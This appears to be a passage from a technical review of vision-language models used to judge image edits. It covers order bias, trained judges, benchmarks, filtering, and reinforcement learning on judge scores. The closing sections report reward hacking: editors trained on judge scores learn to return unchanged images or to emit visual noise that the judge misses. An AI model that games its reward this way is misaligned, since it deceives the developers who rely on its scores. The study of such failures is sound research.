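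|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 84.5% | 19% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 88.5% | 23% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 87.8% | 21% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 6% | 72.6% | 37% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2% | 49.9% | 69% | 36.7% |

The rule removes unstable verdicts without correcting them. If a judge picks the first image whenever it can't tell two edits apart, the rule discards exactly those verdicts, about half of which would have been right by chance. Calculations from the table roughly fit this account, with the discarded verdicts right between 52% and 66% of the time.

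A judge can choose the same edit in both orders and still be wrong. Qwen3.5-Plus chose the same edit both times in 31% of pairs, and in those pairs it was right only 36.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study doesn't explain why. A developer who keeps only the consistent verdicts still needs human labels to check them.

A more lenient version accepts a winner when the judge picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. This lowers Gemini 3.5 Flash's undecided share from 23% to 15%, while its accuracy falls only from 91.4% to 89.3%. It hardly helps Qwen3.5-Plus, which usually picks opposite winners in the two orders.

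Another option is to count the verdict from each order as one vote, as *ReCAST* (2026) does when comparing text-to-image models, so that opposite verdicts give each side one win. That works for comparing two models over many pairs, but it doesn't show which image is better in a pair with opposite verdicts.

Whether to discard unstable verdicts also depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had VLMs pick the best of three or four images generated from each of 300 text prompts, and showed the images in three different orders. Qwen3-VL-4B changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. On the other 40%, the image it chose had a human rating 0.14 higher than a random choice would have given, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts where it changed its choice, its first choice was slightly worse than random.

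For a larger 8B judge with almost no order effect, the same filter mostly discarded good choices. Agreement with a second, weaker judge was a poor filter even for the 4B model, because both favoured the images shown first and could agree for that reason alone. A majority vote over the three orders keeps an image for every prompt, and it raised the 4B judge's advantage over random choice from 0.039 to 0.065. Seo therefore recommends checking the cases a filter rejects as well as those it keeps, and repeating the check whenever the judge changes.

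A better prompt may reduce the order effect. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, written criteria alone narrowed Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap between the two orders only from 30 to 28 percentage points. Adding examples of human preferences with reasons narrowed it to 9 points, and average accuracy rose from 77% to 91%. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, so they may also have taught the judge what the benchmark's raters liked, and the gain could be smaller on other images.

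## Judges trained on human ratings

Besides improving prompts and voting rules, a developer can train a general-purpose VLM to judge edits. The developer usually has several editors carry out the same instructions, asks people to rate the results or choose between them, and adjusts the VLM's weights until its scores match their judgments. The developer then tests the judge on edits left out of training.

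Some trained judges still write their score as text. Others have an added layer, called a head, that turns the model's internal vectors into a number with many decimal places, so two edits almost never get the same score. This difference affects several test results below.

### Learning from pairs of edits

The judge in *EditReward* was trained on human ratings. Six open editing models carried out 9,557 instructions, and trained annotators rated seven results for each instruction from 1 to 4, once for instruction following and once for visual quality. Unrequested changes counted against instruction following. The paper reports "over 200K" preference pairs, which matches the number of pairs that seven results per instruction can form (21 × 9,557 = 200,697). The annotators therefore rated about 67,000 images and never compared two edits directly.

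Only one annotator rated each training image. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality, so a different annotator would probably have reversed some of the preferences.

The standard way to learn from such pairs is to treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of which edit people prefer. If $A$ is the edit with the higher human rating, and the judge gives the two edits scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted probability and the loss are

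$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} \qquad L = -\ln P(A \succ B)$$

Suppose the judge gives the preferred edit 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so $P$ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, $P$ would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training changes the judge's weights to lower the loss, and the gradient with respect to the scores is about twice as large in the second case.

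EditReward's head predicts a mean and a variance for each of the two qualities, and the model averages the two means into one score. A high variance moves $P$ closer to 0.5. If the difference of 0.8 has a variance of 4, $P$ falls from 0.69 to about 0.62. The loss for the wrong order also falls, from 1.17 to about 1.0, so the model can limit the penalty on pairs whose labels look unreliable.

Sometimes two edits tie overall because one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. EditReward puts such a pair into the training data twice, once with each edit labelled the winner. The total loss for the two copies is lowest when the scores are equal, so this mainly teaches the judge to recognise a tie.

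The loss depends only on the difference between the two edits' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the loss. Both edits in a pair share a source image and an instruction, so the loss doesn't make a score of 2 mean the same for "remove the lamp" as for "make the floor wooden". A judge trained this way can pick the better of two edits, but deciding whether either followed the instruction still requires a pass mark set using labelled edits.

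Training on absolute ratings worked much worse than training on pairs. On GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between edits, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.5% before training, 49.6% after training on ratings, and 64.0% after training on pairs. Training improved a stronger model, MiMo-VL-7B, by less, from 57.9% to 65.7%. GPT-5 scored 59.6%.

Random guessing gets about 26% on GenAI-Bench, apparently because judges also have to recognise ties. *RubricRM* (2026), which describes another trained judge, reports mismatched images and wrong labels in some of the benchmark's samples, so small differences in scores on it mean little. On ImagenHub, EditReward's correlation with human scores was 0.35 to 0.36. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better without special training, at 0.38 to 0.42.

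### Two benchmarks called EditReward-Bench

Two papers from late 2025 each introduced a test set called EditReward-Bench. *RubricRM* tells them apart as EditReward-ERB and EditScore-ERB.

EditReward-ERB comes from the annotation project described above. It has 500 groups of two to four edits, each rated by three experts, and the selection favoured edits with similar ratings. A judge gets credit for a group only if it orders every pair in it correctly. On groups of two, EditReward scored 56% to 57%, GPT-5 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6%, so the trained judge did no better than the best general-purpose ones, even on held-out edits from its own data. Over all group sizes, EditReward scored 38.4%, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.0%.

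Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced EditScore-ERB in *EditScore*. Two experts discussed five edits of the same image and jointly ranked them on instruction following, consistency and overall quality, with a separate ranking for each. The rankings produced 3,072 pairs without ties, 944 of them for instruction following. A judge is right only if it gives the preferred edit a higher score, so equal scores count as an error. This explains how untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B could score 46% on instruction following, below the 50% expected from guessing.

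### Labels from models, programs and critiques

Human ratings are expensive, and several judges learned mostly from other labels. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 rated the edits used to train their EditScore models, although Xu and colleagues describe the models as trained on human preference annotations. Luo's team collected 70,000 examples, dropped instructions that no editor could carry out or whose results were too similar, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models of three sizes to write a justification followed by a score. ImgEdit-Judge, released with the *ImgEdit* benchmark, also learned from model ratings.

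A judge trained on another model's ratings can copy that model's mistakes, but it isn't necessarily less accurate than that model. On the instruction-following pairs in EditScore-ERB, the 7-billion-parameter EditScore was right 59% of the time when it scored each edit once and 72% when it averaged four scores. GPT-4.1 was right 67% of the time with one score per edit. Averaging reduces random variation and probably also breaks many of the ties that count as errors.

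A more accurate labelling model didn't produce a more accurate judge. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same subset of edits and trained a judge on each set of labels. GPT-5 itself was right on 75.5% of the overall-quality pairs and GPT-4.1 on 70.5%, but the judges trained on their labels scored 63.8% and 63.7%, respectively.

ADIEE, from the 2025 paper of the same name, was trained on more than 100,000 automatically built examples of good and bad edits. According to Luo and colleagues, the labels came from CLIP scores and the base model was LLaVA-Next-8B. Despite the weaknesses of CLIP described at the start, ADIEE scored 60.0% on GenAI-Bench, about the same as GPT-5.

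*ReasonEdit* uses human ratings of written critiques as well as human scores for the edits themselves. Nine models wrote about 114,000 critiques explaining what was good or bad in an edit, and people rated each critique for logic, accuracy and usefulness, giving about 1.3 million usable ratings. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict these ratings. The judge, built on Qwen3.5-9B, first learned from 12,000 of the best critiques together with the human scores. In a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the judge wrote four critiques of the same edit, the smaller model graded them, and training made the better ones more likely. According to the paper, this stage was added because the judge's assessments were still harsher than people's.

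However, ReasonEdit's head computes its three scores before the model writes the critique, so the critique doesn't determine the scores and the two could disagree. Most of the improvement in the scores also came from the first stage, which raised their correlation with human scores from 0.50 to 0.90. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.93.

In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to work through a checklist. For each of 200,000 instructions, a VLM listed what should change, what should stay and what quality to expect. Other models checked edits against these lists, and a further VLM reviewed their reasoning point by point and kept the most accurate example for each edit. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge on these examples. Leaving out the review lowered its accuracy on their own human-labelled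 pairs from 75.4% to 68.9%.

At this stage, the judge could still make errors, such as accepting an edit for "move to the left of the figure" when the object had moved only slightly. Guo and colleagues therefore added about 10,000 human preferences, using a method that compares several attempts at scoring each edit. Suppose the judge scores the preferred edit 7 and 5 in two attempts, and the other edit 6 and 4. The 7 is higher than both of the other edit's scores, so it gets a reward of 1, while the 5 is higher than only one and gets 0.5. For the other edit, the 4 is lower than both 7 and 5 and gets 1, while the 6 is lower than only the 7 and gets 0.5. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to the 7 and the 4 and weakens the reasoning that led to the 5 and the 6.

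This raised accuracy from 75.4% to 82.2% on the researchers' own pairs and from 73.3% to 78.2% on EditScore-ERB, although the human preferences amounted to less than 1% of the earlier training data. A little human data was also enough for the second stage of DICE.

The table compares the judges on the two benchmarks that most of them were tested on. The EditScore-ERB figures for EditScore, EditReward and GPT-5 come from tests reported in *ReasonEdit*.

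| Judge | Training labels | Base model | GenAI-Bench | EditScore-ERB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADIEE | Automatic, over 100,000 examples | LLaVA-Next-8B | 60.0% | – |
| EditScore | GPT-4.1 ratings, 70,000 examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2% | 72.3% |
| EditReward | Human ratings, 200,000 pairs | MiMo-VL-7B | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Model-written checks, then 10,000 human preferences | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 78.2% |
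| ReasonEdit | Human scores and 12,000 critiques | Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | None for this task | – | 59.6% | 75.2% |

The table can't show which labels are best, because the base models differ too. ReasonEdit's 18-point lead on GenAI-Bench may be partly due to differences in scoring. The GPT and Gemini figures used for comparison are identical to those in *EditReward*, so they probably come from that paper, which may have treated ties differently. On EditScore-ERB, which has no ties, ReasonEdit is only three points ahead of GPT-5.

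ReasonEdit also agreed with people much more closely on data like its training data. On held-out edits from the collection it trained on, its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for instruction following. On IEQA, a collection it had not trained on, the correlation averaged 0.58 over three qualities, which was still the best result of any judge tested there.

### A test of what should have stayed the same

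*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on visual consistency, its term for content preservation. Experts compared 3,506 pairs of edits covering 21 kinds of task. The researchers kept a pair only if one edit preserved the rest of the picture better and was at least as good overall, in visual quality and in following the instruction. The test therefore barely measures whether a judge can tell that an edit followed its instruction.

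| Judge | Jiang and colleagues' pairs | Consistency pairs in EditScore-ERB |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| PVC-Judge | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| EditReward | 67.4% | 78.3% |
| EditScore, average of four scores | 49.2% | 57.8% |

Jiang and colleagues trained PVC-Judge from Qwen3-VL-8B on about 128,000 pairs without human labels. For local edits, a program separated the part that should change from the rest and compared the rest with the source image, using metrics such as SSIM and LPIPS. Inside the edited part, it compared only the properties that the instruction did not ask to change, such as lightness but not hue for a colour change. It used only pairs with a clear winner on which the other metrics agreed. For edits to the whole picture, Gemini 3 Pro chose the winner.

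Training raised PVC-Judge's overall score almost nine points above the base model's, but the gain was smaller on object removal. There, PVC-Judge scored 74%, compared with 69% for the base model and 86% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The low figures for EditReward and EditScore are partly due to how they were tested. The general-purpose models and PVC-Judge saw both edits at once, while EditReward and EditScore scored each edit separately with their own prompts. EditScore may have missed many pairs because it gave both edits the same score, so its 49.2% doesn't mean it was guessing. Luo and colleagues had reported 72.0% for their 7B model on the consistency pairs in EditScore-ERB, but Jiang and colleagues measured 57.8% there for a version with a newer base model. The results may differ because the two teams used different parts of the judge's output.

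Seeing the edits together helps general-purpose models as well. Jiang and colleagues tested four VLMs in both formats, and the models agreed better with people on instruction following, quality and consistency when they saw the edits side by side. On EditScore-ERB, Xu and colleagues reached 85.2% to 86.1% by showing a judge the candidates side by side, against 65.9% for EditScore-7B scoring them one at a time. This change of format helped more than EditScore's training for choosing between edits, but it doesn't help when there is only one edit to check.

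### A newer test that includes instruction following

*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) compares trained and general-purpose judges on instruction following too. The test has 2,251 pairs of edits, and five annotators had to agree unanimously on the winner of each. Many pairs contain two attempts by the same editor, which is what a judge has to compare when its scores train an editor. These are the shares of pairs that a selection of the judges got right:

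| Judge | Instruction following | Consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first | 76.2% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly | 58.5% | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 21.7% | 31.5% |
| EditScore on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 41.6% | 58.9% |
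| EditReward on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.2% | – | 63.7% |

The trained judges are far behind the best general-purpose models on instruction following. Training improved them most on the other two qualities. EditScore's training roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on consistency but added less than one point on instruction following. Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering added almost 18 points on instruction following, more than either training method added to its base model.

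Asking for reasons first doesn't help every model. Qwen3-VL-8B became less accurate when Jiang and colleagues asked it to give reasons before choosing the more consistent edit. The Qwen3.5 result comes from a model with a built-in reasoning mode.

More detailed prompts improved judgments of instruction following about as much as training did. Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 44.0% of the single-image pairs with EditScore's prompts and 56.8% with the benchmark's own, more detailed prompts. The trained version was right on 57.4% of the full set.

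The trained judges' lead on visual quality is harder to interpret. Many figures in that column are below 50%, which suggests that ties count as errors here as well. EditReward's scores rarely tie, so some of its lead may come from finer-grained scores rather than better judgement.

A judge trained for one quality can do much better on it. *PreserveReward* (November 2026) describes a judge built to assess consistency, not whether the edit followed its instruction. The judge's 27-billion-parameter version reached 84.6% on EditReward-Compass without training on that benchmark's data.

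### Why the gains shrink on other data

EditReward and EditScore trail partly because they started from models released in 2025, and the general-purpose models ahead of them are newer. EditReward still outscored its own base model on EditReward-Compass, but its 12-point lead on instruction following was about half its gain on GenAI-Bench.

The training pairs may explain some of the rest. EditReward was trained on edits from six editors. If people usually prefer one editor's results, a judge can get many of those pairs right by recognising that editor's style. That doesn't help when both edits come from the same editor, or from a new one whose failures look different. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits the results on EditReward-Compass.

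Judges also differ in what their scores measure. EditReward counts unrequested changes as a failure to follow the instruction, then averages the instruction-following rating with one for visual quality. It never learned to score each of these qualities separately, which a benchmark that distinguishes them requires.

Low image resolution also limits these judges. EditReward was trained on images resized to 448 × 448 pixels. At that size, a small object takes up only one or two visual tokens, and human labels can't restore the lost detail. On 253 pairs of edits to text in images, EditReward agreed with experts 47.8% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-4o (45.5%).

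EditReward, which was trained on human ratings, also makes some recognisable errors. It tends to overrate bright, saturated pictures. It gave one vividly coloured edit 3.8 out of 4, compared with 2.0 from experts, who found the edit implausible. In another case, the editor changed the right object but badly distorted the background. EditReward gave the result 3.5, although its annotators had been told to mark down such unrequested changes.

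## What judging errors do to filtering, selection and training

A judge's verdicts can decide which edits go into a training set, which of several attempts a user sees, or which outputs an editor learns to repeat. For the first two uses, the effect of the judge's errors follows from three numbers. Let $p$ be the editor's success rate, $t$ the share of successful edits that the judge accepts and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Of all edits, a share $pt$ succeeds and passes the judge, while a share $(1-p)f$ fails and passes anyway. The share of accepted edits that are good is therefore

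$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the editor succeeds 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the successes. If the judge accepts 50% of the failures, 0.54 / 0.74 = 73% of the accepted edits are successes. If it accepts 10% of the failures, the share rises to 0.54 / 0.58 = 93%.

Written as odds, the ratio of good to failed edits among those accepted is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

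Halving $f$ doubles this ratio, while raising $t$ from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 11%. False acceptances therefore reduce the accuracy of the accepted edits far more than false rejections do, since false rejections mostly lead to extra attempts. In Yosef and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted just over half of the inaccurate edits, which puts it close to the 73% case.

The formula also covers a program that has the editor retry until the judge says yes. Let $r = 1 - pt - (1-p)f$ be the chance that the judge rejects an attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of ending with a good edit is

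$$pt\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{pt}{1-r} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

In the example, the lenient judge needs 1.35 attempts on average and the strict one 1.72.

Real attempts are not independent, because some instructions are harder than others. Suppose the editor succeeds on 95% of attempts at half of the instructions and 25% at the other half, which still averages 60%. With the lenient judge, retrying until an edit is accepted gives a good edit for 97% of the easy instructions but only 37.5% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. If a filter judged one edit per instruction, 73% of the edits it kept would still be good. This figure is higher because the filter drops many of the hard instructions, while retrying returns an edit for every instruction. If the editor can't carry out an instruction at all, retrying until the judge says yes always returns a failed edit. A limit on attempts lets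 the program report that it failed.

### Filtering training data

Developers often build training sets from the outputs of existing editors, which include many failures. The supplement to *UnicEdit-10M*, a large dataset built this way, sorts the bad examples into edits with no visible change, edits that don't match their instruction, and edits with other defects, such as deformed limbs. Qwen-Verify, a specially trained VLM, discards image pairs that look the same and writes new instructions for mismatched edits to describe what the editor did. Other models check for poor aesthetics and deformed bodies.

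Pixel metrics can fail to filter out unchanged images because editors often shift pixels slightly even when they make no visible edit. In one of the paper's examples, an editor added a small bottle, and the two images had an SSIM of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Three pairs with no visible change scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.32, the last because of a minor colour artefact. If a filter discards pairs above an SSIM threshold, any threshold low enough to remove one of these failures would also remove the real edit.

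Two experts assembled 390 pairs to test Qwen-Verify, including 50 with no edit. Qwen-Verify identified the unchanged pairs better than SSIM and the other baselines. To score Qwen-Verify's rewritten instructions, GPT-4.1 split each one into single changes. The score is the number of true changes the new instruction covers, minus half a change for each one it invents, divided by the total number of true changes. If the editor made two changes and Qwen-Verify names one of them and invents another, the score is (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

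Rewriting the instruction to match the edit keeps examples that would otherwise be discarded, but the filter must then detect every change. If an editing model removes a lamp and also repaints the wall, and the new instruction mentions only the lamp, a model trained on that example may learn to repaint the wall when asked to remove a lamp.

General quality scores can also miss a defect that runs through a whole dataset. *UnicEdit-10M* reports similar semantic consistency scores for its own dataset and an earlier one, GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M. But the average similarity between faces before and after editing, measured with a face-recognition model, was 0.89 in its own dataset and 0.30 in the earlier one. In one printed example, the edit had changed a woman's apparent ethnicity. A filter based only on the general score would probably have kept such pairs.

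### Choosing the best of several edits

A developer can also have the editor make several candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest. If the judge only answers yes or no and the program picks at random among the accepted candidates, the formula still applies. With the lenient judge from the example, the chosen edit is good 73% of the time, whether the editor made two candidates or 32. Extra candidates raise the chance that at least one passes, but they don't improve the choice among those that pass. Improving that choice requires scores that separate good edits from flawed ones.

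VLM judges often give the same score to good and flawed edits. *From Scale to Speed* (March 2026) generated 32 candidates per instruction and found that, in most cases where the best score was between 7 and 9, more than 15 candidates shared it, including some with errors. The paper's system, ADE-CoT, has the VLM write five yes/no questions for each edit, such as whether the person's head faces forward, and then answer them for each candidate. This raised the benchmark score of each of the three editors tested by about 0.05 points out of 10.

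The choice of VLM also made little difference. The table shows the scores for a single edit and for the best of 32, as chosen by each of three judges:

| Editor | Single edit | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen-VL-MAX | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 6.02 | 6.57 | 6.64 | 6.69 |
| BAGEL | 6.37 | 7.00 | 6.91 | 7.03 |
| Step1X-Edit | 6.40 | 7.16 | 7.16 | 7.16 |

Choosing from 32 candidates added 0.5 to 0.8 points, while switching judges changed the result by at most 0.13. However, GPT-4.1 assigned the benchmark scores using the VIEScore prompt, which the selecting judges also used. If these models all overlook the same errors, choosing edits with those errors would still look like an improvement.

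ADE-CoT also saves computation by judging blurry previews and dropping weak candidates early. This is risky because a small edit may not be visible yet, and 40% of the candidates with low early scores later scored high. ADE-CoT therefore adds two checks to the general score. One measures whether the changed pixels lie in the region that the instruction concerns, and the other measures whether the preview matches a caption of the intended result. These checks reduced the number of promising candidates dropped by mistake from 235 to 86. A candidate counted as promising if the judge itself later gave the finished image a high score.

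*BlenderGym* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared VLM judges' choices with people's on a different task, in which VLMs edit 3D scenes by changing program code and then pick which of two rendered results is closer to a picture of the goal. Fifty people made 7,950 such choices. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, while the best VLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with them 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One Qwen model consistently favoured the second candidate, regardless of which edit it was. These are 2024 models and the comparison covered only five scenes, but the judges had a picture of the correct result, which judges of image edits usually lack.

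BlenderGym runs these comparisons as a knockout tournament, so the best of 32 candidates has to win five in a row. If each comparison were right 66% of the time and the errors were independent, the best candidate would win the tournament 13% of the time. At 79% accuracy, it would win 31% of the time. The real figures are probably higher, since many of its opponents are easy to beat.

Gu and colleagues reduced these errors by repeating the tournament with the candidates in a new random order and then holding a final among the winners. On 16 tasks, more repetitions led to choices closer to the goal. With enough repetitions, the small open model InternVL2-8B chose better than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in a single tournament. This works when errors vary between runs, but not when a judge always picks the second candidate, because every shuffled tournament then has a random winner.

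### Training an editor on the judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, the editor makes a group of edits for the same instruction, the judge scores them, and training makes the edits with above-average scores more likely. A common way to compute the size of the push for edit $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.

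Training changes the mistakes an editor makes, whereas filtering only removes some of its outputs. Suppose that 60 of 100 edits succeed, 36 fail visibly and 4 fail in a way the judge can't detect. The judge accepts 90% of the successes, 5% of the visible failures and 90% of the undetectable ones. It therefore accepts about 59 edits, 9% of which are failures. Training might turn 20 of the visible failures into successes and the other 16 into undetectable failures. The judge would then accept 90 edits, 20% of which are failures. The editor would have improved, but the share of failures that the judge accepts would have risen from 13.5% to 90%, and the judge's overall acceptance rate would overstate the editor's success rate.

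Dividing by $\sigma$ can also magnify noise in the scores, a problem *UniWorld-V2* (2025) describes. If four edits score 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the values of $A$ are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97 give the same values, although all four edits may be fine and the differences may be noise. *UniWorld-V2* therefore drops groups with a high mean and a low variance. This raised its editor's benchmark score only from 7.74 to 7.76.

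Luo and colleagues compared judges by training the same editor, OmniGen2, on the scores of each. These are the results on GEdit-Bench, a benchmark that scores edits out of 10:

| Judge used in training | Instruction and preservation | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 |
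| EditScore-7B, average of four scores | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B, average of four scores | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 |

Training with the smallest general-purpose judge made the editor slightly worse overall, because image quality fell by more than the other score rose. Training with the 72B model improved the editor, raising its score on ImgEdit's benchmark from 3.40 to 3.60, almost as much as with EditScore-7B (3.63). Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the 72B model fails to guide training effectively, and report that training with it was unstable.

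GEdit-Bench may also favour EditScore, because the benchmark normally uses GPT-4.1 with the VIEScore prompt, and EditScore was trained on GPT-4.1's ratings from a version of that prompt. An editor trained to score well on EditScore may therefore also exploit GPT-4.1's errors. On a third benchmark, EmuEdit, training with EditScore-7B raised DINO similarity from 0.82 to 0.87, while CLIP similarity to the caption of the desired result hardly changed. DINO similarity is usually measured against the source image, so the increase could reflect better preservation or edits that change too little.

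Luo and colleagues trained one judge on GPT-4.1's labels and another on GPT-5's. The two were about equally accurate, but the judge trained on GPT-4.1's labels spread its scores more widely (a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53). The editor trained on that judge also scored higher, whether GPT-4.1 did the scoring (6.38 against 6.29) or GPT-5 did (5.83 against 5.77). The researchers conclude that the spread of a judge's scores can matter more than the accuracy of its labels. The differences are small, though, and a wider spread should help only if it separates better edits from worse ones, since dividing by $\sigma$ removes any overall stretching of the scale.

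Training requires a score for every edit the editor makes, so cost limits which judges developers can use. *PreserveReward* notes that this makes proprietary VLMs impractical as judges in training. The cheaper open models are weak at detecting unrequested changes. In the paper's tests on pairs of edits, Qwen3.5-9B identified the more consistent edit 40% of the time and the 397-billion-parameter version 60%. The paper's judge learns from copies of itself that also receive matching close-ups of the two images. After training, it needs only the full images, so the close-ups add no cost when it scores an editor's outputs.

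### Editors that exploit the judge

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on text-to-image generation, defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse or to have undesirable visual patterns. An image-editing model can do this especially easily by leaving the source image unchanged.

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at first trained Qwen-Image-Edit with a reward that averaged two scores from 0 to 1, one for carrying out the instruction ($E$) and one for preserving everything else ($C$). An unchanged image has $E = 0$ and $C = 1$, so it gets a reward of 0.5, while a flawed but real edit with $E = 0.6$ and $C = 0.3$ gets only 0.45. The editor learned to return images nearly identical to the source. Its score for following instructions and preserving content fell from 8.15 to 0.94 out of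 10, while its image quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71.

The judge may have scored every image correctly here, since an unchanged image does preserve everything. The error was in how the researchers combined the scores. Giving $E$ a weight of 0.6 helped, but the editor's overall score was still 6.51, below the 7.54 it had before training. The researchers then switched to

$$R = E\,(0.6 + 0.4\,C)$$

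which gives the unchanged image 0 and the flawed edit 0.43. With this reward, the overall score rose to 7.84. Like VIEScore's product and ImgEdit's cap, the formula prevents good preservation from making up for a missing edit.

When the *UniWorld-V2* team trained an editor with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the edits drifted from the source image. A 7B judge reduced the problem. The variation in scores collapsed early in training with both judges but stayed high with a 32B judge. But size alone didn't help in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Training with Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the editor's score on ImgEdit's benchmark from 4.35 to 4.28, and training with the 8B version left it almost unchanged at 4.36. Training with the team's own specialised 8B judge raised it to 4.42. This judge also gave lower scores during training than the Qwen judges did, and the researchers infer that the general-purpose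 models overlook minor changes.

Results also depend heavily on the training setup. *UniWorld-V2* reports that using the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores as the reward raised Qwen-Image-Edit's overall GEdit-Bench score from 7.54 to 7.76. When Zhao and colleagues tried the same kind of reward on the same editor, the score fell to 4.06. They attribute the drop to noisy scores, but the two teams also used different training data and amounts of training, so the reward alone may not explain the gap.

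Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, replace scores with two checklists. For each of 16 candidate edits, a VLM lists the requested changes that are missing and the changes that nobody requested. A language model merges these lists into one shared checklist for each kind of error, removing duplicates. The VLM then checks every candidate against both lists, and each candidate's two rewards are

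$$r_1 = -(\text{missing changes}), \qquad r_2 = -(\text{unintended changes})$$

Training normalises the two counts separately within the group before adding them, so that the one that varies more doesn't drown out the other.

The researchers trained FLUX.1 Kontext with several versions of the reward and used EditScore to grade the results out of 10, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
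|---|---|
| No training | 5.21 |
| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Unintended changes only | About 0 |
| Both counts, added before normalising | 4.35 |
| Both counts, normalised separately | 5.88 |
| EditScore's scores for instruction following and consistency | 3.78 |

When the reward counted only missing changes, the editor changed too much. When it counted only unintended changes, the editor had learned by about training step 170 to produce visual noise. Noise destroys everything the edit should have preserved, but the VLM reported almost no unintended changes in it. The editor was exploiting this error to earn a high reward.

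The last row is surprising because training on two of EditScore's own scores lowered the overall EditScore. This may be because the overall score includes image quality, which this reward left out. Luo and colleagues saw an improvement when they trained on the overall score, though with a different editor and training method.

The checklists seem to have been accurate. Two annotators confirmed that 553 of the 565 items were visible in the images, and they found no obvious omissions in 58 of 60 groups. Pooling the lists may explain why so little was missing, since a change the VLM overlooks in one candidate can still be listed for another. Smaller models were much less reliable. In a test on 20 edited images of five artificial scenes, each image had up to three unintended changes. The smallest pair of models counted these changes correctly 40% of the time, and the largest pair 70%.

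Ten people also compared edits without knowing which editor had made them. They preferred the checklist-trained editor in 61% of 600 judgments and the EditScore-trained one in 23%. When the researchers trained OmniGen2 with the checklists, people preferred the trained version in 54% of judgments and the original in 29%. In *UniWorld-V2*'s user study, people also preferred the trained version of FLUX.1 Kontext to the original, both for following instructions and for image quality. Training on a judge's scores can therefore produce edits that people like better.

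These comparisons don't show when further training would stop helping, because people rated only the finished editors. None of these editing studies appears to have tracked human ratings alongside the judge's scores during training. The closest evidence comes from text-to-image generation. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the reward and PickScore, a separate automatic measure of human preference, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By then the model had drifted towards an anime style. It also sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned, because the judge scored pictures of people higher.
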